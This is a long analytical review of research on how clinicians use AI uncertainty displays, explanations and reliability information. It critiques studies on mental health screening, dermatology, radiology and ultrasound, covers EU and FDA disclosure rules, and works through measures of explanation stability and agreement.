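Clinicians did take part in a study of distribution plots, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed five clinical psychologists, just over half of the screening team at an online clinic in Denmark. The model used questionnaire answers to predict which of four conditions a patient needed treatment for: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia. The psychologists thought aloud while trying it on four invented patients.

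The developers estimated the model's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, as Duan and colleagues did for their spinal tuberculosis maps. They generated 100 predictions per patient, switching off 5% of the network each time. The screen showed these as violin plots, one for each treatment. The position of the shape on a scale from 0 to 100% shows the predicted probability, and its spread shows how much the 100 predictions differ. A wide shape from 50% to 95%, for example, means that small changes to the network changed the prediction a lot.

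The psychologists kept mixing up "confidence" and "uncertainty", even though the researchers had defined both at the start. They could still read the plots. One correctly described a prediction of 20–40% for social phobia as one the model was "a lot more unsure about". Another would pay little attention to the exact probability and send a patient to the whole team for review if the shapes for different treatments overlapped too much. A third was not sure how wide a shape had to be to count as wide.

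That last doubt is reasonable, because the width depends partly on the developers' choices. Switching off 20% of the network instead of 5% would normally give wider shapes for the same patient. Clinicians can use the width only if somebody has checked that wider shapes go with more errors and told them what width is too wide to trust. The psychologists wanted the tool to tell them when not to trust it.

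The plots shaped how the five participants thought about risk. They were willing to let the model send clear cases straight to an interview, but would review uncertain ones themselves. They did not want it to reject patients or make diagnoses, and they worried that it ignored suicide risk and the patient's own written account. These limits are sensible, but they reflect only what five people said they would do. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether the plots improved anyone's decisions. One psychologist also reported trusting the model more "because I agree with it", and added that both the psychologist and the model could be wrong.

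*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate visual display on 196 German-speaking adults recruited through Prolific. Participants chose between models that read handwritten digits. A *global* view showed every image in the dataset as a point on a map, with uncertain points marked. *Local* examples showed individual digits that the model had labelled certain or uncertain. One group saw only accuracy percentages, and the other also saw the pictures.

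The people who saw the pictures rated two equally accurate models. One had fewer uncertain points and was appropriately uncertain about badly written digits, while the other had more uncertain points and was uncertain about the wrong digits. People trusted the first more, giving it an average rating of 2.91, compared with 3.51 for the second, on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust. Newen and colleagues conclude that the pictures support trust calibration.

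When asked what they had based their judgement on, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the individual examples. The better model was ahead on both, but only the examples are a good reason to trust it. Counting uncertain points would favour an overconfident model, which has few of them because it rarely reports low confidence. A fairer test would compare an overconfident model that has few uncertain points with a well-calibrated one that has more.

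The pictures did not produce significantly more trust or satisfaction than percentages alone, and some people found the coloured background of the map confusing. The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have relied on the right predictions.

### Rankings in place of probabilities

Some developers choose not to print the model's probabilities. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a diagnostic tool for clinics in Uganda and neighbouring countries that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. Its language model lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each. These probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.275 and were least well calibrated for critical conditions. Because clinicians would take a printed probability at face value, the developers show the diagnoses in rank order, each with a bar and a severity label.

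The tool also offers a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered the test results. Before that, it suggests questions to ask the patient, then tests to order.

Leaving out an unreliable probability is better than printing it, but the lengths of the bars are still proportional to the probabilities. A clinician who sees one bar three times as long as the next will probably conclude that the first diagnosis is about three times as likely, which is the judgement the developers wanted to prevent. Showing only the rank order would avoid this, but it would hide how far apart the probabilities are. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 would look the same as 0.40 and 0.38, although the second pair calls for much more caution.

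There is also little evidence that the ranking deserves more trust than the probabilities. The right diagnosis came first in 8 of 10 test cases and in the top three in all 10, but the test cases came from the same templates as much of the training data. Ten cases are also too few to judge calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gave each answer a confidence of about 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time. If every bin held a single case, each right answer would leave a gap of 0.2 and each wrong one a gap of 0.8, for an average of 0.32. So if the published error of 0.275 comes from the same ten cases, it could be due to the small sample as much as to poor calibration.

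Walusimbi and colleagues have not reported testing the display on clinicians, though two clinician co-authors are trying out the system. The developers could use a few hundred cases from local clinics to recalibrate the probabilities, then test a percentage, a frequency and a ranking with the people who will use them.

### Reliability metadata instead of explanations

In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (XAI is explainable AI), Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) propose replacing explanations produced after a prediction with "reliability metadata", a set of indicators about the tool in general and the case at hand. They argue that physicians mainly need help judging whether to rely on a particular piece of advice, and that such explanations don't provide it. Their examples of reliability metadata are calibrated confidence scores, relevant reference cases, and out-of-distribution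 alerts, which warn that a patient is unlike those in the training data.

The proposal fits the clinician's problem well. A nurse who reads that lactate raised the predicted probability still has to work out whether the prediction is right. If she learns that the tool was wrong for half of the similar patients, she has a direct reason for caution. She can also check the reference cases herself. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) criticise common explanation methods because physicians can't use them to verify a prediction.

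Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, describe clinicians' misuse and disuse of AI second opinions as a critical barrier to using them in practice.

But metadata can mislead in the same way as a bad confidence score. In the income experiment, people followed wrong advice more often when the figure beside it was high, whether that figure was the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases. Reference cases may also do more to persuade clinicians than to help them judge the advice. In the sore throat study by Gomez and colleagues, clinicians agreed with the AI most often when it showed similar images, but the AI made no errors, so the study couldn't test whether the images helped clinicians catch them.

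One problem with alerts is false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients on a ward are unlike the training data, and an alert catches 18 of them but also goes off for 5% of the other 980. That makes 67 alerts, of which 49 are false. When about three in four alerts are false, staff may start to ignore them all.

It is also unclear what a clinician should do when the indicators conflict. For example, a tool might show a confidence of 0.9 and no alert, but have been right for only 6 of 10 similar patients. If these indicators help predict the outcome, developers could use them to improve the probability instead of asking a busy nurse to combine three signals in her head. Showing them separately makes more sense if she may have information the model lacks. For instance, she may see that the six patients the tool got right had all had heart surgery and this one had not.

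Replacing explanations with metadata would lose some of their other uses. One of Kelly and colleagues' invented patients had low scores on every questionnaire, and several psychologists were unsure what was wrong with him. The explanation pointed to his answer that he had a phobia, which at least one psychologist had missed. No confidence score or alert would have drawn attention to that answer. One psychologist did spot the phobia from the violin plot instead. The proposal is more convincing as a case for adding metadata than for removing explanations.

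Even a display that produced ideal reliance might not be worth having. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that evaluations based on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when the AI is useful to clinicians. A nurse could follow every correct alert and dismiss every incorrect one, but gain nothing if she was already about to call the doctor about the patients they flagged.

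### What regulators ask developers to disclose

The EU AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside body to assess their safety. Under Article 13, developers must give users instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances known to affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also explain how to interpret the output, where applicable. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias and disregard the system's advice. The Act does not require a confidence score for each case. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is meant for AI in products already covered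 by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not binding, so it has no comparable deadline. Its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, explains which tools are not regulated as medical devices. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Tools that analyse medical images do not qualify. For AI tools that count as devices, draft guidance published in January 2025 recommends that the labelling describe performance and known limitations. Both regulators ask mostly for information about the tool as a whole or about broad groups of patients. Hospitals need this information to choose a tool, but the income experiment suggests that an overall accuracy figure will do little to help a clinician decide about one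 patient.

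## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

A common argument for explanations is that they help clinicians catch errors. Suppose the ward tool gives the man recovering from bowel surgery a predicted probability of 0.82 and lists a high lactate as the main reason. The nurse knows that the lab has just withdrawn that result because of a sample mix-up, so she discounts the prediction. The hypothesis is that an explanation lets a clinician spot a bad reason and so reject a bad prediction. Three conditions have to hold:

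1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact drove the model's output. If lactate barely affected the 0.82, the mix-up is no reason to doubt it.
2. The clinician can judge the reason. The nurse can recognise a false lactate result, but she may not know whether a highlighted patch on an X-ray should matter.
3. Bad predictions come with visibly bad reasons, and good predictions mostly don't.

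The third condition is hard to meet. Suppose a tool makes yes/no predictions for 100 patients and gets 80 right. Its reasons look bad for 12 of the 20 wrong predictions and 16 of the 80 right ones, so bad-looking reasons are three times as common among the wrong predictions (60% against 20%). But a nurse who reversed every prediction with a bad-looking reason would fix 12 errors and make 16 new ones. She would do better to examine the patient again when the reason looks bad.

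To test whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad, researchers have to compare how often clinicians follow wrong advice with and without an explanation. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show this, because accuracy also rises when an explanation persuades clinicians to follow a tool that is usually right.

### Biased models and X-rays

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to OR Manager's *Study* (2023). They diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure, and half of them saw an explanation with each AI decision. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and explanations.

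The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell substantially when they used a biased model. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

The screen showed the model's bad reasons, so the second condition is more likely to have failed than the first. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that a heat map shows which part of an image a model used, but not which feature of that part. Highlighted ribs could mean that the model used bone density or something in the lung behind them. To spot the bias, a clinician had to guess that the model was treating thin bones as a sign of old age, and old age as a reason for its diagnosis.

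*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared physicians with different levels of expertise in reading X-rays. According to Nicolson and colleagues, task experts did not improve significantly with explanations, but non-experts could benefit. The paper's title limits that benefit to correct advice. Helping non-experts accept correct advice is useful, but it doesn't show that they would reject incorrect advice.

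### Sonographers estimating gestational age

Nicolson and colleagues asked ten UK clinicians (nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar) to estimate gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart, working first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation.

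The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images. Its explanation showed the four closest matches, with heat maps and boxes marking the areas that looked alike. The model bases its estimate on these comparisons, so the explanation should be more faithful than a justification written afterwards. However, the four matches accounted for only 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

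| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Of the changes between the last two columns, only the rise in confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and practice may have contributed to it.

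Nicolson and colleagues give a p-value of 0.6 for the further fall in error, but they tested the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired comparison, using the change the paper lists for each participant, gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5-day improvement to a 1.7-day worsening. A sample of ten people is too small to rule out a useful effect.

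Six participants did better with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and clinical experience, predicted who would improve.

The largest changes seem to come more from explanations persuading participants to follow or ignore the model than from helping them spot its errors. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. That participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so the easiest way to improve was to follow it more often.

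The last row of the table uses a new measure. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need answers that are either right or wrong, which doesn't suit an estimate in days. Nicolson and colleagues instead ask whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and whether she then moved towards it:

- **Appropriate reliance**: the model was closer and she moved towards it, or it was not closer and she didn't.
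- **Under-reliance**: the model was closer, but she didn't move towards it.
- **Over-reliance**: the model was not closer, but she moved towards it.

Suppose the true gestational age is 30 weeks, a sonographer first estimates 26 and the model's estimate is 29. If she moves to 28, her reliance is appropriate. If the model's estimate is instead 36, it is further from the true age than hers, so moving from 26 to 27 counts as over-reliance even though her estimate has improved by a week. Nicolson and colleagues intend this, because they are judging whether her behaviour was justified, not whether it made her estimate more accurate.

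The measure counts any move towards the model's estimate, however small, and an estimate made a day later can move that way by chance. A clinician who always moved towards the model would score well if its estimates were usually more accurate than hers. A score of 69% therefore doesn't show that participants could tell the model's good estimates from its bad ones. With explanations on screen, under-reliance was still about twice as common as over-reliance.

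### Written explanations for skin conditions

Language models can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to judge than a heat map. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on lay people and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below come from the December 2025 preprint and match those that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports from the journal version.

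The 623 lay participants each sorted 12 skin images into melanomas and ordinary moles. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its diagnosis and confidence, and all but one group also saw a heat map, similar images or a text explanation by the language model GPT-4V. Without the AI, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI.

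| Shown with the diagnosis and confidence | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was still higher with text because the AI was right on five out of six images. If the same effects held for a less accurate AI, text would lead to higher accuracy than the plain diagnosis only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The extra harm from text when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the differences in overall accuracy between the formats were not.

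This experiment did not meet two of the three conditions. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, so the text did not describe what had driven the prediction. The text also made wrong diagnoses sound reasonable. When the image model misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a warning sign of melanoma. A lay reader is unlikely to recognize that as a bad reason. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.

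The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, which covered conditions such as Lyme disease and a type of skin lymphoma. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With the AI, that rose by 21.5 percentage points on the four main conditions, which implies a gain of about 27 points when its advice was right. When its advice was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any type of explanation, and none of the changes was significant.

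The physicians improved least with text explanations, gaining 17.7 points compared with 25.8 when they saw only the diagnosis and confidence. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice, and Zewe, in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors. The accuracy figures can't establish either claim. The physicians' first diagnoses were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. With about 38 physicians per explanation type, each given two or three wrong suggestions, there would have been only about 11 correct first diagnoses per type for the AI to change. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not change the score. The lay participants started at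 69.7%, so their mistakes showed up in the accuracy figures.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only on images where the AI was right. This measure has a similar problem, because someone who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential if she happened to miss every image the AI got wrong. With two such images of average difficulty, that would happen to about 78% of physicians but only 9% of lay people. People with less skill are more likely to be counted as deferential whether or not they defer, which weakens the finding that deferential participants had lower accuracy to begin with.

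This problem also affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. Deferential participants were about 7 percentage points more common among the students (p = 0.037), but some of those students may simply have known less dermatology.

The physicians' confidence gives the hypothesis some support. Without AI, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.08. With text explanations, it was 0.49, a significant difference. The explanations did not make physicians more accurate than the diagnosis alone did, but if the stronger correlation holds up, they could help doctors recognise when they need a second opinion.

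Showing the AI's advice before the physicians answered raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points in the text group, the largest increase for any format. This increase represents only about four people, since each combination of format and order had about 19 physicians. Final accuracy did not depend on the order in either group.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

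Explanations did improve radiologists' accuracy in another experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

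Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (p = 0.001) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040). But Spitzer and colleagues' figures on what radiologists did with wrong diagnoses don't fit their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

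| Shown by GPT-4 | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it showed its step-by-step reasoning as when it didn't. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with a wrong explanation, so radiologists had flaws to notice, although these may not have been obvious. The group's gain probably came from following more of the right advice, and partly from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer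 significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, but that excluded many cases where an explanation could have made a difference.

Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed most of the wrong first choices, although a reminder of the alternatives might have been expected to guard against errors. Justifying each item on a list may make it look as if the first has already been compared with the others and found more likely.

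Heat maps added little for another group of specialists. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

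### Reasons that users can check

An explanation may also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found this among 27 people solving visual puzzles with no clinical content. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, and was about the same (48.8%) when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed with the answer alone (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

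In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave similar puzzles to 100 people in five groups. People who saw a text explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its predicted probabilities corrected 38%, but the differences between formats were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

The result was very different when 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

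| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, as the hypothesis predicts. People who saw the explanations were more accurate than the AI. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

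One plausible reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the argument. A reader can go back to the passage and see whether a step follows. With a visual puzzle, she has to translate the words into shapes first. Reading an X-ray is probably closer to the visual puzzle. An explanation that cites a lab result or a line in the notes is closer to the logic question, because a clinician can check it against the chart. Cohen and colleagues did not test this reason, and their result may not carry over to a ward.

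### The case for keeping explanations

Defenders of explanations can reply that researchers have mostly tested poor ones. No participant in the ultrasound study had used heat maps to analyse images before, and one complained that the marked areas often had nothing to do with the scan. Nicolson and colleagues suggest training clinicians to use explanations, and linking the explanations to diagnostic guidelines and to how clinicians already reason.

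The quality of explanations seems to affect clinicians' trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three and could increase or decrease it in two. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations were the most likely to increase trust, while complex or contradictory ones could reduce it. But all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and in the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, trust rose without a clear gain in accuracy. A later eye-tracking study does claim such a gain in its title, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), but this would be evidence that explanations help clinicians spot errors only if accuracy improved on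 cases where the AI was wrong.

There is little evidence that training helps. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a short introduction to a skin lesion tool on 418 lay people in the UK. Everyone judged 15 cases with the same display of a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Only the introduction varied: some people saw no examples, some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and some also learned that rotating or blurring an image could change both the prediction and the explanation.

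Examples alone made little difference to how closely people's ratings matched the tool's performance. Information about the tool's limitations had some effect on ratings of individual predictions, but not consistently across the measures. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The particular cases people saw mattered much more than what they had read beforehand. Since everyone saw the same explanations, the experiment can't show whether explanations helped. Ventura and colleagues also measured ratings, not decisions, and participants read for only a few minutes, whereas a hospital could offer weeks of supervised practice.

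Changing when clinicians see an explanation might work better than changing what it contains. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The tool could then give a brief reason when the two agree, and show similar cases or conflicting findings when they don't. Clinicians would then have more to read only when it could change their decision. But the tool would also show its most persuasive material to clinicians who disagree with the AI, including those who are right, so researchers should test it on many cases where the AI's advice is wrong.

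Even when explanations don't help clinicians catch errors, they can point out something a clinician has overlooked, as in Kelly and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to outperform people when the signs of disease were subtle. Pointing to the right patch of skin could help most in those cases.

Developers can also use explanations to look for faults before a tool reaches the ward. A clinician with one X-ray has little reason to suspect that a highlighted rib means the model is estimating age instead of detecting disease, but a developer who compares thousands of heat maps may notice that the model keeps highlighting bone in older patients. This method isn't reliable, because Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal shortcuts like this. A more direct check is to test the model on patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer,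 such as people over 80 who don't have the disease it associates with old age.

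## How is the consistency or coherence of an explanation measured?

The ward tool listed three reasons for predicting that the man recovering from bowel surgery would need intensive care: his respiratory rate, blood pressure and lactate. A developer could run the explanation again, change his respiratory rate by one breath per minute, switch to another explanation method or retrain the model, and check each time whether the reasons stay the same. Researchers use "consistency" or "stability" for all four checks, although an explanation can pass one and fail another. Faithfulness (whether the reasons drove the prediction) and coherence (whether they make clinical sense) are separate properties.

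| Property | What researchers compare | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under small input changes | Explanations before and after a slight change in the patient's data | Change in explanation ÷ change in input |
| Repeatability | Several runs with the same patient, model and method | Variance of each factor's score |
| Agreement between methods | Two explanation methods applied to one model | Share of top factors in common |
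| Agreement between models | Retrained or different models that make the same prediction | Average rank correlation |
| Faithfulness | The explanation and the model's actual behaviour | Error in predicting how the output changes |
| Coherence | The explanation and clinical knowledge | Clinicians' ratings |

### Comparing two lists of reasons

Suppose one explanation's top three factors are lactate, age and respiratory rate, and another's are lactate, urea and heart rate. Jaccard overlap divides the number of factors on both lists by the number on either:

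Jaccard overlap = 1 / 5 = 0.2

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which drew on a study of machine learning practitioners, instead uses *feature agreement*, the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common. For the same two lists, feature agreement is 0.33. Rank agreement counts a shared factor only if it has the same position on both lists, sign agreement only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement only if it does both. If both lists put lactate first, but it raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other, rank agreement is 0.33 and sign agreement is 0.

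The same overlap of 0.2 is also much less likely to be a coincidence when a model has more inputs. Two random lists of three factors would share at least one 40% of the time if the model had 20 inputs, but only about 4% of the time if it had 200.

Rank correlations compare whole lists. For n factors, where d is the difference between a factor's two ranks, Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

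Spearman's ρ runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If two explanations rank the same five factors, but the second and third are swapped and so are the fourth and fifth, ρ is 0.8. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of factors that both explanations put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In this example it is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses both measures to compare explanations before and after a small change in the input. It ranks factors by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so neither measure would change if lactate switched from raising the risk to lowering it by the same amount.

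### Small input changes and repeated runs

One nurse may count 24 breaths a minute and another 25. The difference has little clinical meaning, so the explanation should hardly change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the usual formal version, called Lipschitz stability:

‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here x₁ and x₂ are two versions of the patient's data, φ gives the attribution scores for each, and the bars measure the size of a difference. L limits how much the explanation can change per unit of change in the input, so a smaller L means a more stable explanation. Heat maps made from raw gradients, which show how sharply the output responds to each pixel, fail this condition in practice. Methods such as SmoothGrad are meant to fix this by averaging.

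Lipschitz stability depends on the worst case. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) instead adds small random noise to the input and measures the average change in the explanation. The score is 1 if the explanation doesn't change and falls toward 0 as the average change grows.

An explanation should change when the prediction does. If one extra breath a minute moved the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.45, an identical explanation would be suspicious. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a measure called relative output stability, which accounts for this by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's logits.

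An explanation can vary from run to run on identical data if the method uses random sampling. SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, averages how much each input changes the prediction across different combinations of the other inputs. One version, TreeSHAP, calculates this average exactly for models built from decision trees. Another, KernelSHAP, works for any model but estimates the average from a sample of those combinations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports a variance across repeated runs of 0 for TreeSHAP and 0.007 for KernelSHAP.

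A variance that small can still matter if the features' scores are close. If lactate scores between 0.10 and 0.16 across runs and age scores between 0.12 and 0.18, their order could change from run to run. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* therefore measures how much the distributions of scores overlap.

### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, which researchers call the *disagreement problem*. *Explainability in action* compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of the patient. Both methods explained random forest predictions on four clinical datasets. The average rank correlation between their leading factors was 0.66 on one dataset, 0.46 on caesarean sections, 0.16 on breast cancer and 0.08 on diabetic retinopathy. The standard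 deviation for retinopathy was 0.49, so the methods agreed well for some patients and ranked the factors in nearly opposite order for others. Some of that spread comes from very short lists, since the correlation between two rankings of two factors can only be 1 or −1.

Both methods may be correct. Suppose a patient's lactate is 9 and the model treats every value above 4 alike. His lactate raises the predicted risk a lot compared with an average patient's, but makes no difference compared with a lactate of 8.5 or 9.5. A method that uses the first comparison would rank lactate at the top, and one that uses the second would leave it out.

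In the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that testing a single explanation method is not enough to call a model's explanations stable in general. They report that 84% of practitioners in one study had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They say developers should test several methods or limit the claim to the one they used, and submissions to regulators should name the method.

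Elangovan and Ting studied three neural networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They used two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to make heat maps for each image before and after fine-tuning, the later part of training. They included only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their main measure is Jaccard overlap applied to pixels, usually called *intersection over union*. They also report the correlation between the two maps.

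| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Which model has the most stable heat maps depends on the method used to produce them. InceptionV3 ranks first with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods.

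The correlations give a very different ranking, with ResNet50V2 the most stable network under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting describe it as a universal failure. Overlap may be less informative here because they counted every pixel above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a low cut-off can produce large highlighted areas, and two unrelated maps that each covered 80% of an image would have an overlap of about 0.67. A claim of stability should therefore specify the measure as well as the model and the method.

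Low stability isn't necessarily a fault in this experiment either, because some of the changes in the heat maps may reflect what the networks learned during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised their AUROC from about 0.97 to at least 0.99.

### Retrained and different models

When a vendor updates its tool, the reasons behind the tool's predictions may change even if its accuracy doesn't. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) showed that this can happen when only the *random seed* changes, which is the number that determines the random choices made in training. The Durham University team trained the same network with several different seeds to detect oedema on chest X-rays, and accuracy stayed close to 76%.

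To compare the explanations, they trained a simple classifier to guess which of two versions of the network had produced each one. If it guesses correctly with accuracy M:

consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |M − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess at random and 0 if it is always right. The chest X-ray networks scored 0.33 with SHAP, which means the classifier was right about 83% of the time. Support vector machines, an older type of model, scored 0.94, but they were classifying handwritten digits. Neural networks scored only 0 to 0.22 with SHAP on the digits, so the gap between the two types of model is even wider when they do the same task.

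A classifier can detect tiny differences that no radiologist would notice, so a score of 0.33 doesn't mean that two-thirds of each explanation changed. In Watson and colleagues' sample images, the differences were partly over the lungs and heart and partly in the background.

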